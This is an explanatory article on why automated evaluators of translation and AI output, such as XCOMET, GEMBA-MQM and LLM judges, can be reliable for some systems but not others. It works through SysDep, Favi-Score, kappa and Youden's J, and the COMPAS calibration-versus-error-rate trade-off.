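# When Automated Evaluators Are Reliable for Some Systems but Not Others

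## Automated evaluators and how they are checked

An automated evaluator is a program that scores the output of another program in place of a person. Developers of translation software, chatbots and AI agents use evaluators to compare versions of a product and to rank it against rivals. The system under test is the model or program being scored. To check an evaluator, its makers usually ask people to rate outputs from several systems, then report one average figure for how well the evaluator matches those ratings. The human reference is whatever the evaluator has to match, whether ratings, votes or verified answers.

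An automated evaluator can score one system's outputs too high and another's too low and still agree well with human judgments overall. This difference in error between systems is called system dependence. Whether the usual checks would detect it depends on what evaluators compute and what the checks measure.

### Learned metrics and AI judges

The oldest automated evaluators in common use count words. BLEU, from 2002, scores a translation by the short word sequences it shares with a human translation of the same text. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) traces the development from such counts to today's evaluators, and notes that counting can give a correct paraphrase a bad score because it uses different words.

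A learned metric is a model trained on human ratings to score the quality of an output numerically. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early one, also called COMET, for machine translation. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent one from Google. The researchers modified Gemma 3, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, to output a number instead of text, then trained it on ratings from WMT, a yearly machine translation contest. Some of these ratings are overall scores from 0 to 100, mostly by non-experts. Others come from professional translators who mark individual errors, with a minor error generally counting one point and a major error five. To score a new translation, the metric reads the source passage, the translation and, if there is one, a human reference translation.

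An AI judge is a general language model prompted to evaluate an output. The user describes the task and the standard in the prompt, includes the output, and asks for a grade or a choice. *Beyond Case Law*, a 2026 test of question answering about statutes, uses a judge that marks each answer correct or incorrect. An AI judge doesn't need to be trained on ratings, so people can use it on a new task as soon as they have written the prompt.

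These programs now do most of the rating because they are cheaper and faster than people. Juraska and colleagues still consider human evaluation the most reliable method, but they think regular human studies are infeasible when strong new models appear every month. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) treats the cost of one more AI judgment as negligible and each human label as expensive. Some evaluations still rely on people for the final ranking. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) gave participants in the 2025 WMT contest an automatic ranking to help them write up their systems, and announced that a human ranking would replace it.

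### One output, two outputs, whole systems

An evaluator can grade an output by itself or choose the better of two outputs for the same prompt. Choosing adds a source of error, because the order in which the two outputs appear can change the verdict. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured this effect by showing evaluators each pair in both orders. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, gave almost identical verdicts across repeated runs, yet it chose the output in one of the two positions about 69 per cent of the time. An unbiased evaluator would choose each position half the time. High repeatability therefore does not show that an evaluator's verdicts are correct.

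People usually use automated evaluators to find out which system is better, so they average results over many outputs. They may report the mean metric score over a test set, the share of answers that a judge passes, or the share of comparisons that a system wins. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) describes this routine for translation, where the metric scores individual passages and those scores are then aggregated for each system. Averaging cancels out random errors, but it doesn't remove an error that shifts the scores of most of one system's outputs in the same direction, however large the test set.

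On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A Bradley–Terry model turns these pairwise votes into a ranking. It assigns every system a positive strength, and the predicted chance that a system with strength a beats one with strength b is a/(a + b). All the strengths are fitted together so that these predictions match the recorded votes as closely as possible, and the systems are then sorted by strength. Even two systems that were never compared directly can be ranked this way, through the opponents they share.

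### Checking an evaluator against people

Researchers usually check an evaluator's numerical scores by correlating them with human ratings of single outputs. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and Spearman's measures how closely their rank orders match. Both run from −1 to 1, and neither detects a constant offset, so an evaluator that scores every output one point higher than people do correlates perfectly with them. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 AI judges reached a correlation of 0.80 with human ratings, but only 27 of those also passed a stricter test, which compared their agreement with human raters to the raters' agreement with each other.

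That stricter test used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Two raters who each pass 90 per cent of outputs at random will agree 82 per cent of the time without either having read anything. Kappa subtracts this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa corrects raw agreement for chance, meaning the agreement two unrelated raters would reach if each kept its own share of passes and fails. A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, reports a case in which raw agreement was 80 per cent but kappa was 0.59. On graded scales, raw agreement can also understate how closely raters agree, because it counts a near miss as a full disagreement. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), an AI judge matched the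 experts' score exactly on only two thirds of items on a five-level scale. A version of kappa that penalises near misses lightly came to 0.84, within the range of 0.74 to 0.90 that the experts reached with each other.

Raw agreement is still a common headline figure, and Norman and colleagues tested how much it overstates the quality of current judges. They ran 21 models from nine providers, released up to March 2026, on three sets of human-labelled comparisons. The overstatement was largest for weak judges, most clearly on JudgeBench, which has 350 items labelled for objective correctness. Llama 3.3 70B, a widely used open model, agreed with the labels on 66 per cent of items, where guessing would get about 50 per cent, and its kappa was 0.28. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest judges in the study, had 96 per cent agreement and a kappa of 0.88.

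On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which can explain only part of it. With three possible labels and chance agreement of one third, 85 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, but the judges near that level had kappas of about 0.5. The rest of the gap probably arises because the raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. Norman and colleagues also suppressed the step-by-step reasoning that several of these models normally do before answering, so the same judges may do better in ordinary use. Their results still show that a judge's performance on one benchmark is a poor guide to its performance on another. For example, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench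 and twentieth on JudgeBench.

When the aim is a ranking, a more direct check is to compare how the evaluator and people order whole systems. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of systems that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Five systems form ten pairs, so an evaluator that gets one pair wrong has a tau of (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Tau is the same whether the wrong pair is at the top of the ranking or the bottom, although leaderboard readers mostly care about the top.

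An evaluator that does better on single outputs does not always do better at ranking systems. Juraska and colleagues compared their metric with its predecessor on English–German translation, using a measure related to tau at each level. Accuracy in ordering single translations rose from 53.2 to 55.5 per cent, while accuracy in ordering systems fell from 87.4 to 85.8 per cent. The *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) reports a similar split between types of evaluator. Large language models did well at ranking systems, while older metrics that use a reference translation did better on single passages. Developers also validate their evaluators at different levels. According to the survey by Oliva and colleagues, BLEU was originally validated on system averages and Prometheus, an AI judge, on single outputs, so their published correlations are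 not comparable.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the pass rate

When an evaluator passes or fails each output, we can calculate exactly how its errors change a system's average score. Sensitivity (q1) is the share of truly good outputs that the evaluator passes, and specificity (q0) is the share of truly bad outputs that it rejects. Youden's J, defined as q1 + q0 − 1, is 0 for an evaluator that passes good and bad outputs at the same rate and 1 for a perfect one.

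*Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports results for its legal judge on answers by GPT-4o. Human raters found 72.0 per cent of the answers correct. The judge passed 61.2 of those 72.0 points, a sensitivity of 0.85, and rejected 27.1 of the remaining 28.0, a specificity of 0.97, so J is 0.82. Raw agreement was 88.3 per cent, but the judge's pass rate for GPT-4o was 62.1 per cent, about ten points below the human raters' figure. Most of its errors were rejections of correct answers, for instance ones that were factually right but underspecified.

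The general formula follows from sorting the passes by where they come from. Let θ be the system's true accuracy, the share of its outputs that are good. The judge passes a fraction q1 of these, which contributes θ·q1 to the pass rate. The bad outputs make up 1 − θ of the total, and the judge wrongly passes a fraction 1 − q0 of them. The expected pass rate p is therefore

p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

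If a system's true accuracy is θ = 0.70, and a judge passes 90% of correct outputs (q1 = 0.90) and fails 80% of wrong ones (q0 = 0.80), the measured accuracy is p = 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.69. This is close to θ only because the judge's errors nearly cancel. In every 100 outputs, it fails 7 correct ones and passes 6 wrong ones. Lee and colleagues show that whether such errors cancel depends on the system's true accuracy. This judge overrates any system with a true accuracy below two thirds and underrates any system above it. For example, at θ = 0.30, p would be 0.41.

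Rearranging the formula gives p = (1 − q0) + J·θ, a straight line with slope J. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) concludes that if the same q1 and q0 apply to two systems, the measured gap between them is J times the true gap, and their order is preserved. With J = 0.70, a true lead of ten points appears as seven. The paper therefore recommends choosing judges by J, or by balanced accuracy, which is J rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In one of its examples, 8.3 per cent of 1,000 outputs broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 76 per cent of the violations and cleared 85 per cent of the acceptable outputs, while judge B caught 57 per cent and cleared 92 per cent. Judge A has the higher J, 0.61 to 0.49, but B has the higher raw accuracy, 90 per cent to 85, because violations are rare.

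Kappa also depends on the share of good outputs, θ. The judge with q1 = 0.90 and q0 = 0.80 has a kappa of 0.69 on a system with θ = 0.70. On a system with θ = 0.95, the same judge's kappa drops to 0.39, even though its raw agreement rises from 87 to 89.5 per cent.

### Why one pooled figure is not enough

All of this assumes that q1 and q0 are the same for every system. A validation that pools outputs from several systems cannot test this assumption, as an invented example shows. Systems A and B are equally good and contribute the same number of outputs.

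| | True accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Agreement with people | Judged pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.875 | 0.755 |
| System B | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.865 | 0.625 |
| Pooled | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.870 | 0.690 |

The pooled row describes the judge from the worked case, with the same respectable kappa of 0.69. It would look the same if the judge had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 on both systems. Yet the judge scores A thirteen points above B, although the two are equally good, and an error of that size could also hide a real lead for B. Calculating raw agreement separately for each system barely helps, because the judge makes about as many errors on A as on B, though of opposite kinds. Collot and colleagues advise including outputs from several models in the labelled set. This is necessary, but the difference in errors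 shows up only if someone then splits the labels by system.

Numerical scores have the same problem. In *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024) observe that correlation over outputs pooled from different systems tests whether human ratings rise with the metric's score in the same way for every system. They add that this relationship may differ between systems, as they found for XCOMET, a leading translation metric.

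The suspicion that an evaluator's reliability depends on the system being evaluated predates AI judges. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (Novikova, Dušek and colleagues, 2017) tested 21 automatic metrics on three programs that turn data about restaurants and hotels into sentences, and concluded that "metric performance is data- and system-specific". The correlation between a simple form of BLEU and human ratings of informativeness was 0.30 for TGEN, but only 0.08 for LOLS and 0.07 for RNNLG. Two features of the study weaken these figures as evidence. First, TGEN ran on just one of the three datasets, and on that dataset the best word-based metric reached 0.20 for LOLS, which narrows the difference. Second, RNNLG produced very few poor sentences, and correlation falls when all outputs are of similar quality, even if the metric treats them no differently. A correlation or kappa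 that varies between systems may therefore reflect the systems' outputs more than the evaluator. Separating the two requires comparing the evaluator's errors on outputs of the same true quality.

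## Measuring how much a metric's error depends on the system

Von Däniken and colleagues take outputs that a metric scored equally and check whether people's ratings of them differ between systems. They summarise the differences in a single number, SysDep (system dependence), which shows how far the scores would mislead someone who reads them the same way for every system. A high SysDep does not by itself prove that the metric treats systems unequally, because the method groups outputs by metric score rather than true quality.

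### Calculating SysDep

The calculation needs outputs from every system, each with both a metric score and a human rating. For each system k, the researchers estimate a curve f_k(m), the average human rating of that system's outputs with metric score m. They also estimate a pooled curve, f_G(m), from the outputs of all systems combined. Comparing systems by their metric scores relies on something like the pooled curve, because the comparison assumes that a score of 0.8 means the same quality for every system.

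The expected deviation, ED(k), is the average gap between the two curves at the scores that system k actually received:

ED(k) = average of f_G(m) − f_k(m) over system k's outputs

SysDep = largest ED − smallest ED

ED is positive when the pooled curve overrates the system and negative when the curve underrates it. In an invented example, a metric gives only two scores, 0.7 and 0.9, and each of two systems gets 0.7 on half of its outputs and 0.9 on the other half. Human ratings are 0 for a perfect translation and negative otherwise.

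| | Human rating at score 0.7 | Human rating at score 0.9 | Average human rating | Average from pooled curve | ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | −5 | −1 | −3 | −4.5 | −1.5 |
| System B | −9 | −3 | −6 | −4.5 | +1.5 |
| Pooled | −7 | −2 | −4.5 | −4.5 | 0 |

The metric gives A and B the same average score, although people rate A three points higher. SysDep is 1.5 − (−1.5) = 3, the full difference that the metric missed. Within each system, higher metric scores still go with better human ratings, so a pooled correlation would be positive and would not reveal this error.

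Real metrics produce a continuous range of scores, and the curves have to be estimated from scattered ratings. Von Däniken and colleagues use isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the metric's score rises and assumes nothing else about the curve's shape. Suppose four translations have metric scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and human ratings of −8, −3, −5 and −1. The middle two ratings fall as the score rises, so the method replaces both with their average, and the fitted curve runs −8, −4, −4, −1. The researchers repeat the fit on 200 bootstrap samples, each drawn at random from the ratings with replacement, so that the estimate does not depend on a single fit.

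Isotonic regression replaces ratings with averages of neighbouring ratings, which leaves a system's overall average unchanged. Apart from small differences due to resampling, ED(k) is therefore the system's average according to the pooled curve minus its average human rating. For the same reason, the EDs of equally sampled systems average about zero, so if the pooled curve overrates one system, it must underrate others. A system's ED can also change when a new system joins the pool, even if its own outputs and the metric stay the same.

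### XCOMET on Chinese–English translation

The main case uses data from the 2023 WMT contest. *Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2023) describes how professional translators marked the errors in 1,177 segments, mostly sentences, from each of 15 Chinese–English systems. The scoring scheme deducts the usual one point for a minor error and five for a major one, and 25 for a segment too garbled to analyse. The ensemble version of XCOMET, which combines three trained models, won that year's metrics contest.

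At an XCOMET score of 0.7, von Däniken and colleagues found an expected human rating of −5.2 for one system and −10.2 for another, a difference equal to one major error per segment. The deviations were smaller when averaged over all of each system's scores. ED ranged from −0.82 to 1.996, which gives a SysDep of 2.816. If the two systems at these extremes had been equally good, XCOMET's scores, converted to the human scale, would have put them 2.8 points apart.

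That is a large error for this contest. In the human evaluation, average scores ranged from −2.10 for the best system to −6.57 for the worst, a range of 4.47 points, and six systems in the middle were within 0.67 points of each other. The worst system, NLLB-Greedy, ranked 15th in the human evaluation but 12th by the metric. To gain three places, it had to overtake a system that people rated at least 1.14 points higher.

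NLLB-Greedy is a single multilingual translation model that Freitag and colleagues added to the contest because they expected its output to differ from that of the submitted systems. Its promotion would fit the idea that a metric errs more on unfamiliar kinds of output, though one system is weak evidence.

The human reference translation in the Chinese–English data, which XCOMET uses along with the source, is also known to contain many errors. The professional translators rated it below 11 of the 15 systems, and Freitag and colleagues found that it lowered every metric's correlation with human judgment. Some of XCOMET's SysDep may therefore come from the poor reference, for instance if the metric penalises good translations for differing from it.

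### GEMBA-MQM and a metric that reads only the system's name

GEMBA-MQM had a SysDep of 1.58 on the same language pair, a little over half of XCOMET's. It is an AI judge that prompts GPT-4 with three worked examples to mark the errors in a translation without a reference. The usual validation favors XCOMET instead. In the contest's overall ranking, an average of correlations and accuracies across ten tasks, XCOMET's ensemble scored 0.825 and GEMBA-MQM 0.802. A user who chose by that ranking would have picked the metric with the larger system dependence on Chinese–English. It is hard to attribute the difference in SysDep to the type of evaluator, because only XCOMET used the bad reference.

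The contest also included Random-sysname, a deliberately useless metric that doesn't use the translation at all. It applies a hash function, which turns text into an arbitrary but repeatable number, to the system's name to give each system a mean between 0 and 9. Each segment then gets a random score around that mean, with a standard deviation of 2. Random-sysname is an extreme case of system dependence because its scores depend only on the system's name and chance. It still scored 0.529 in the overall ranking.

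We can estimate the SysDep of such a metric. Within one system, the random scores are unrelated to quality, so each f_k is flat at that system's average human rating. If the means assigned to the names are also unrelated to quality, the pooled curve is nearly flat too, at the average of all systems, which is −4.21 for Chinese–English. The pooled curve then underrates the best system by 2.11 points and overrates the worst by 2.36, so SysDep is 4.47, the full spread of the human averages. XCOMET's SysDep is 63 per cent of what a metric with no information would get, and GEMBA-MQM's is 35 per cent.

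A metric that gave every translation the same score would also reach a SysDep of 4.47, even though it treats all systems the same. SysDep therefore combines a metric's unequal errors across systems with its failure to detect real differences in quality.

Raw SysDep values are hard to compare across language pairs because the spread of human scores differs. In the 2023 human evaluation, the machine systems' average scores spanned 2.46 points for Hebrew–English and 10.51 for English–German. A SysDep of 2 would be close to the level of a useless metric for Hebrew–English but a fairly minor fault for English–German. Dividing SysDep by the spread of the human averages would make the values easier to compare.

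### How much of SysDep could be chance

SysDep is the difference between the largest and smallest estimated EDs, so random error tends to increase it. Even if a metric had no system dependence, the largest and smallest of 15 independent estimates with normally distributed errors would differ by about 3.5 standard errors on average. A standard error of 0.2 points would therefore produce a SysDep of about 0.7 by chance alone, and including more systems would increase it further.

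Von Däniken and colleagues use a split-half check, which compares results from two halves of the same data. A deviation that comes from the metric should appear in both halves, whereas a chance deviation usually will not. The result was weaker for English–German than for the other language pairs. One likely reason is that English–German has only 460 rated segments per system, compared with 820 for Hebrew–English and 1,177 for Chinese–English. Its segments are also whole paragraphs, in which errors add up and ratings vary more. The English–German figures are therefore less reliable, especially where two metrics have similar values.

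More ratings would not remove errors in the human reference. Only one translator annotated each segment in the Chinese–English and English–German data. If a strict translator rated more of one system's output than of another's, the difference in strictness would appear in ED as metric error.

The method also requires many human ratings, which limits its use. The Chinese–English analysis draws on 17,655 human-rated translations, enough to rank the 15 systems directly by their average human ratings. SysDep is therefore most useful for auditing a metric on past data before using it on new systems, though a good result on old systems does not guarantee a good one on new ones.

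### Separate error rates for each system and each pair

The same research group had earlier found that system dependence made it harder to correct metrics statistically. In *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems*, von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2022) modelled metrics that pass or fail each output. They used the formula that relates a system's pass rate to its true accuracy, given the metric's sensitivity and specificity. Their theory assumes that these last two rates are the same for all systems, but when they applied it to English–German systems from the 2021 WMT contest, most trained metrics performed differently from system to system. They therefore estimated sensitivity and specificity separately for each system, from 527 human-rated translations each, and listed the assumption of equal rates as a limitation.

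Separate estimates require many human labels when the metric is weak. For BLEURT, the best metric in that analysis, sensitivity and specificity were both about 0.6, so Youden's J was only 0.2. The paper includes calculations for a metric of this quality applied to dialogue systems, with 10,000 automatic ratings. With 600 human-labelled outputs for estimating the error rates, the smallest difference between two systems that can be detected reliably is 11 percentage points. With 5,000 labelled outputs, it is still 8 points.

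A year later the group moved from pass/fail grades to pairwise verdicts. *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation* (Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues, 2023) describes a metric's errors with a table of nine probabilities. For each possible human verdict (the first output is better, the second is better, or they are equal), the table gives the chance that the metric returns each of these verdicts. Multiplying the true shares of wins, ties and losses by this table gives the shares the metric will produce.

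They first ignored these errors and checked only whether the metric rated one system better significantly more often. On average, the metrics agreed with the human evaluation on 47 per cent of chatbot pairs, 55 per cent of summarisation pairs (judged on relevance) and 52 per cent of translation pairs. Most disagreements were differences that were significant by the metric but not in the human evaluation. Some of these differences may be real, because the human evaluation of chatbots had only 50 comparisons per pair, while the metrics had 1,000. Sign errors, in which the metric rates a system significantly better and people rate it significantly worse, are more clearly mistakes. They occurred in 10 per cent of chatbot pairs, 19 per cent of summarisation pairs and 7 per cent of translation pairs.

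Deriu and colleagues found that the table of nine probabilities differed for every pair of systems. They think this is because metrics are biased towards the types of output that certain systems produce. Each pair therefore needs its own human labels, and the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of systems. The 11 translation systems in their study form 55 pairs. Correction with these labels eliminated the sign errors, but the metrics contributed little to the correction. For translation, the procedure used 34 per cent of the available human labels without a metric and 33 or 34 per cent with one.

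### Favi-Score for pairwise verdicts

A table of nine probabilities for every pair is awkward to read. Von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2024), in *Favi-Score*, reduced it to one number that shows which of two systems a metric's errors benefit. Every disagreement with the human verdict helps one of the systems. Turning a human preference into the opposite preference shifts the winning margin (wins minus losses) by two, while turning a tie into a preference, or a preference into a tie, shifts it by one. The Favi-Score is the average shift per error:

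Favi-Score = (margin according to the metric − margin according to people) / number of errors

The Favi-Score runs from −2 to 2, and positive values mean that the errors favour the first system. In one of the paper's examples, people compare two systems on 1,000 inputs and prefer the first 600 times and the second 300 times, with 100 ties. The metric gives the first system 470 wins, 220 losses and 310 ties, and disagrees with people on 480 inputs. The first system's margin falls from 300 to 250, and dividing this change by the number of disagreements gives a Favi-Score of −50/480, or about −0.10. The metric is wrong on nearly half of the inputs, but its errors almost cancel and the first system still wins easily.

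A Favi-Score of exactly zero guarantees the correct order, however many single verdicts are wrong, because the margin is then the same as in the human evaluation. The paper also argues that metrics with a low score will tend to preserve the correct ranking regardless of their accuracy. That claim is less secure, because the score is an average per error, while a reversal depends on the total shift in the margin, which is the Favi-Score multiplied by the number of errors. In the example the total is 50 comparisons, enough to reverse any contest that the first system had won by fewer than 50. A metric that makes a single error in 1,000 comparisons can have the maximum score of 2, but that error shifts the margin by only 2 comparisons.

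The researchers applied the measure to chatbots, summarisation and translation, and every metric showed some favouritism. The favouritism was larger and more variable for summarisation than for translation. Pairs of systems that a metric ranked in the wrong order tended to have larger Favi-Scores, but the relationship was modest, with a Spearman correlation of −0.25 between the score and agreement on the order.

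Their most detailed case is COMET-22, a later version of the COMET metric, on English–German translations from the 2022 WMT contest. Human raters placed ref-B, a set of human translations, in the top group. COMET-22 ranked it much lower, and its errors went against ref-B in comparisons with every other system. Its errors favoured a system called QUARTZ, which it ranked well above where the human raters did. The Favi-Score also detected that COMET-22 strongly underrated a system called M2M100. The rankings could not show this because human raters had already put M2M100 last, so its position did not change.

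Ties can make a metric seem to favour one system more than it does. When people compared the systems Online-W and JDExploreAcademy, they preferred the first in 24.1 per cent of cases and the second in 18.6 per cent, a margin of 5.5 points. COMET-22 scored the first higher in 57.5 per cent of cases and the second higher in 42.2 per cent, a margin of 15.3 points, which the paper presents as an exaggerated win. But people called 57 per cent of these comparisons ties, while COMET-22 produced almost none, because two numerical scores are rarely identical. A metric that agreed with every human preference and split the ties in the same ratio would have produced a margin of 12.9 points. Much of the apparent favouritism could therefore come from forcing a choice where people saw no difference. The paper does not separate this effect from a bias towards one system's style.

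The group lists several limits of the Favi-Score. The score measures favouritism only relative to a particular set of human ratings, which the paper treats as correct. Comparing scores between different pairs of systems assumes that the human ratings are equally consistent for both pairs. The score is unstable when there are few errors, and it provides no way to correct the favouritism it detects. The first two limits also apply to SysDep.

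### Related measurements since 2025

No other group appears to have recalculated SysDep for newer metrics or translation systems, so the published values describe the field in 2023. The general finding has independent support from *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024), which tested 48 AI judges as rankers of whole systems and found that judges were biased for or against particular systems. That study covers chatbot answers and a different kind of evaluator, which suggests that system dependence is not limited to translation metrics.

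*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) presents a measure closer in form to ED. It calculates how far a judge's precision, the share of passed answers that are correct, deviates for one model's answers from its value across all models. Like SysDep, it starts from the judge's verdict and measures what that verdict indicates about each system's answers. It also has the same difficulty with systems of unequal quality. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 for every model has a precision of 91 per cent on a model that is right 70 per cent of the time, but only 66 per cent on one that is right 30 per cent of the time. The measured deviation can therefore come partly from the models' accuracy and not from the judge.

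Recent work on statistical correction also recognises the problem but does not measure it this way. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing two models is more fragile than estimating the accuracy of one, because the assumptions behind a correction may not hold equally well for both. Researchers who validate translation metrics do not yet routinely require a metric to treat systems equally. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) names three important criteria for a method of comparing metrics: easily interpreted results, the ability to tell metrics apart, and a stable ranking. A method could meet all three and still recommend a metric with a high SysDep.

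## Two meanings of treating systems equally

SysDep compares outputs that received the same score and measures how far their true quality differs between systems. We could instead compare outputs of the same true quality and measure how far their scores differ between systems. The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about the same evaluator. If the systems differ in quality and the evaluator makes mistakes, at least one of the comparisons will show a difference.

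### Equal error rates and equal calibration

An evaluator has equal error rates if outputs of the same true quality get the same distribution of scores whichever system wrote them. It has equal calibration if a given score corresponds to the same average true quality whichever system earned it. With S for the score and Q for the true quality:

Equal error rates: P(S | Q, system) is the same for every system

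Equal calibration: E(Q | S, system) is the same for every system

Equal error rates mean that a pass/fail judge has the same sensitivity and the same specificity for every system. Equal calibration means that a pass is equally likely to be correct for every system, and the same is true of a fail. Under equal calibration, in the notation of von Däniken and colleagues, every system's curve f_k coincides with the pooled curve f_G, so SysDep is zero.

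Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 on two systems, A and B. A has a true accuracy of 0.80 and B has a true accuracy of 0.40. The table covers 100 outputs from each system.

| | System A | System B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Good outputs that pass | 72 | 36 | 108 |
| Bad outputs that pass | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Share of passes that are good | 0.947 | 0.750 | 0.871 |
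| Share of fails that are good | 0.333 | 0.077 | 0.158 |

The judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both systems, but system B produces 60 bad outputs that it could wrongly pass, and system A produces only 20. Passing the judge is therefore much stronger evidence that an output is good when the output comes from system A.

To calculate SysDep, we replace each verdict with its pooled value. A has 76 passes and 24 fails, so its estimated accuracy is 0.76 × 0.871 + 0.24 × 0.158, or about 0.70. The same calculation for B gives about 0.50. The EDs are −0.10 and +0.10, and SysDep is 0.20, half the true difference between the systems. Yet the error rates are identical for the two systems, and the raw pass rates of 76 and 48 per cent put them in the right order.

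Conversely, a judge can have a SysDep of zero and still treat two systems in a way few people would call equal. Suppose that, for both systems, 90 per cent of the outputs a second judge passes are good, as are 20 per cent of those it fails. Its SysDep is zero. To match the systems' true accuracies, it must pass 86 per cent of A's outputs and 29 per cent of B's. Its sensitivity is then 0.96 on A and 0.64 on B, so it rejects 36 per cent of B's good outputs but fewer than 4 per cent of A's.

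### Why an imperfect evaluator cannot have both

This conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that black and white defendants rated high-risk were equally likely to reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both claims were correct. In those records, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, and with rates that far apart the program could not have satisfied both ProPublica's and Northpointe's measures of fairness.

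Her argument rests on one equation, which also applies to a pass/fail judge. Let V be the share of passes that are good. A system's good passes make up θ·q1 of its outputs and its bad passes (1 − θ)(1 − q0), and the ratio of bad passes to good ones is (1 − V)/V. Rearranging gives

1 − q0 = θ/(1 − θ) × (1 − V)/V × q1

If V and the sensitivity q1 are the same for two systems but θ is not, the specificity q0 has to differ. With V and q1 both at 0.90, specificity would be 0.60 on system A and 0.93 on system B. The exception is a judge that never passes a bad output, which has V = 1 on every system, whatever its sensitivity. Its fails would still mean different things for different systems, because the fails of a better system include more good outputs.

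Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, closed this loophole with a proof that covers every possible score. They start from calibrated scores, so that 70 per cent of the outputs scored 0.7 are good, and so on for each score and each system. A system's average score then equals its true accuracy θ. Let x be the average score of its bad outputs and y the average score of its good ones:

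(1 − θ)x + θy = θ, which gives x = θ/(1 − θ) × (1 − y)

Equal error rates require x and y to be the same for both systems. For system A the equation becomes x = 4(1 − y), and for system B it becomes x = ⅔(1 − y). Both equations can hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, so every good output must score 1 and every bad output must score 0. If the systems have the same accuracy, the two equations are identical and an imperfect evaluator can satisfy them.

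The proof requires only that each output is either good or bad, that the labels are correct, and that the scores are probabilities. The outputs and scores can be produced in any way. Many metrics don't provide probabilities, but an equally calibrated metric can be converted by replacing each score with the share of good outputs among those with that score. The proof uses only the average scores of good and bad outputs, so it also rules out weaker conditions than fully equal error rates.

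Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which an evaluator can nearly meet all the conditions only if it is nearly perfect or the systems are nearly equal in quality. The conflict is therefore small when the systems are close in quality. If the judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 scores two systems with accuracies of 0.72 and 0.70, an answer it passes is correct with probability 0.920 for the first system and 0.913 for the second.

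### How much of XCOMET's SysDep could be noise

Von Däniken and colleagues compare an automated evaluator to a measuring stick, which should not change length with the object it measures. A stick of constant length gives equal readings for equal objects, which corresponds to equal error rates across systems. Their formula instead measures whether calibration is equal across systems, so a stick of constant length with some random error can still get a high SysDep.

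The XCOMET results on Chinese–English follow the pattern of the worked example. The two systems people rated highest have the lowest EDs, and the four they rated lowest have the highest. Von Däniken and colleagues attribute this to a metric that depends on the system. They do not estimate how much of this pattern noise alone would produce, but their published figures allow a rough estimate.

Suppose a metric's score rises in a straight line with true quality, plus a random error that behaves identically for every system. A very high score is then partly luck, and the pooled curve allows for this by pulling every estimate towards the overall average. If r is the correlation between scores and human ratings over all outputs, then

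ED(k) = −(1 − r²) × (system k's human average − overall human average)

In the worked example, r² is 0.50 and the systems lie 0.20 above and below the average, which reproduces the EDs of −0.10 and +0.10. XCOMET's correlation on Chinese–English was 0.65, so noise alone would lower ED by 0.58 for each point of human rating. A straight line fitted to the 15 published EDs falls by 0.52 per point. Over the 4.47 points between the best and worst systems, noise would produce a SysDep of about 2.6, and the measured value is 2.8. The noise estimate is approximate because the human ratings are heavily skewed and the fitted curves are not straight.

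Scores for weak metrics support the same conclusion. BLEU has a SysDep of 4.23, close to the 4.47 that a metric with no information would get.

The split-half check cannot rule out this explanation. XCOMET's SysDep on Chinese–English was at most 0.68 between random halves of a single system's ratings, so sampling error cannot account for the SysDep of 2.8. But the pull towards the overall average creates a difference only between systems of different quality, and random halves of one system have nearly the same average quality.

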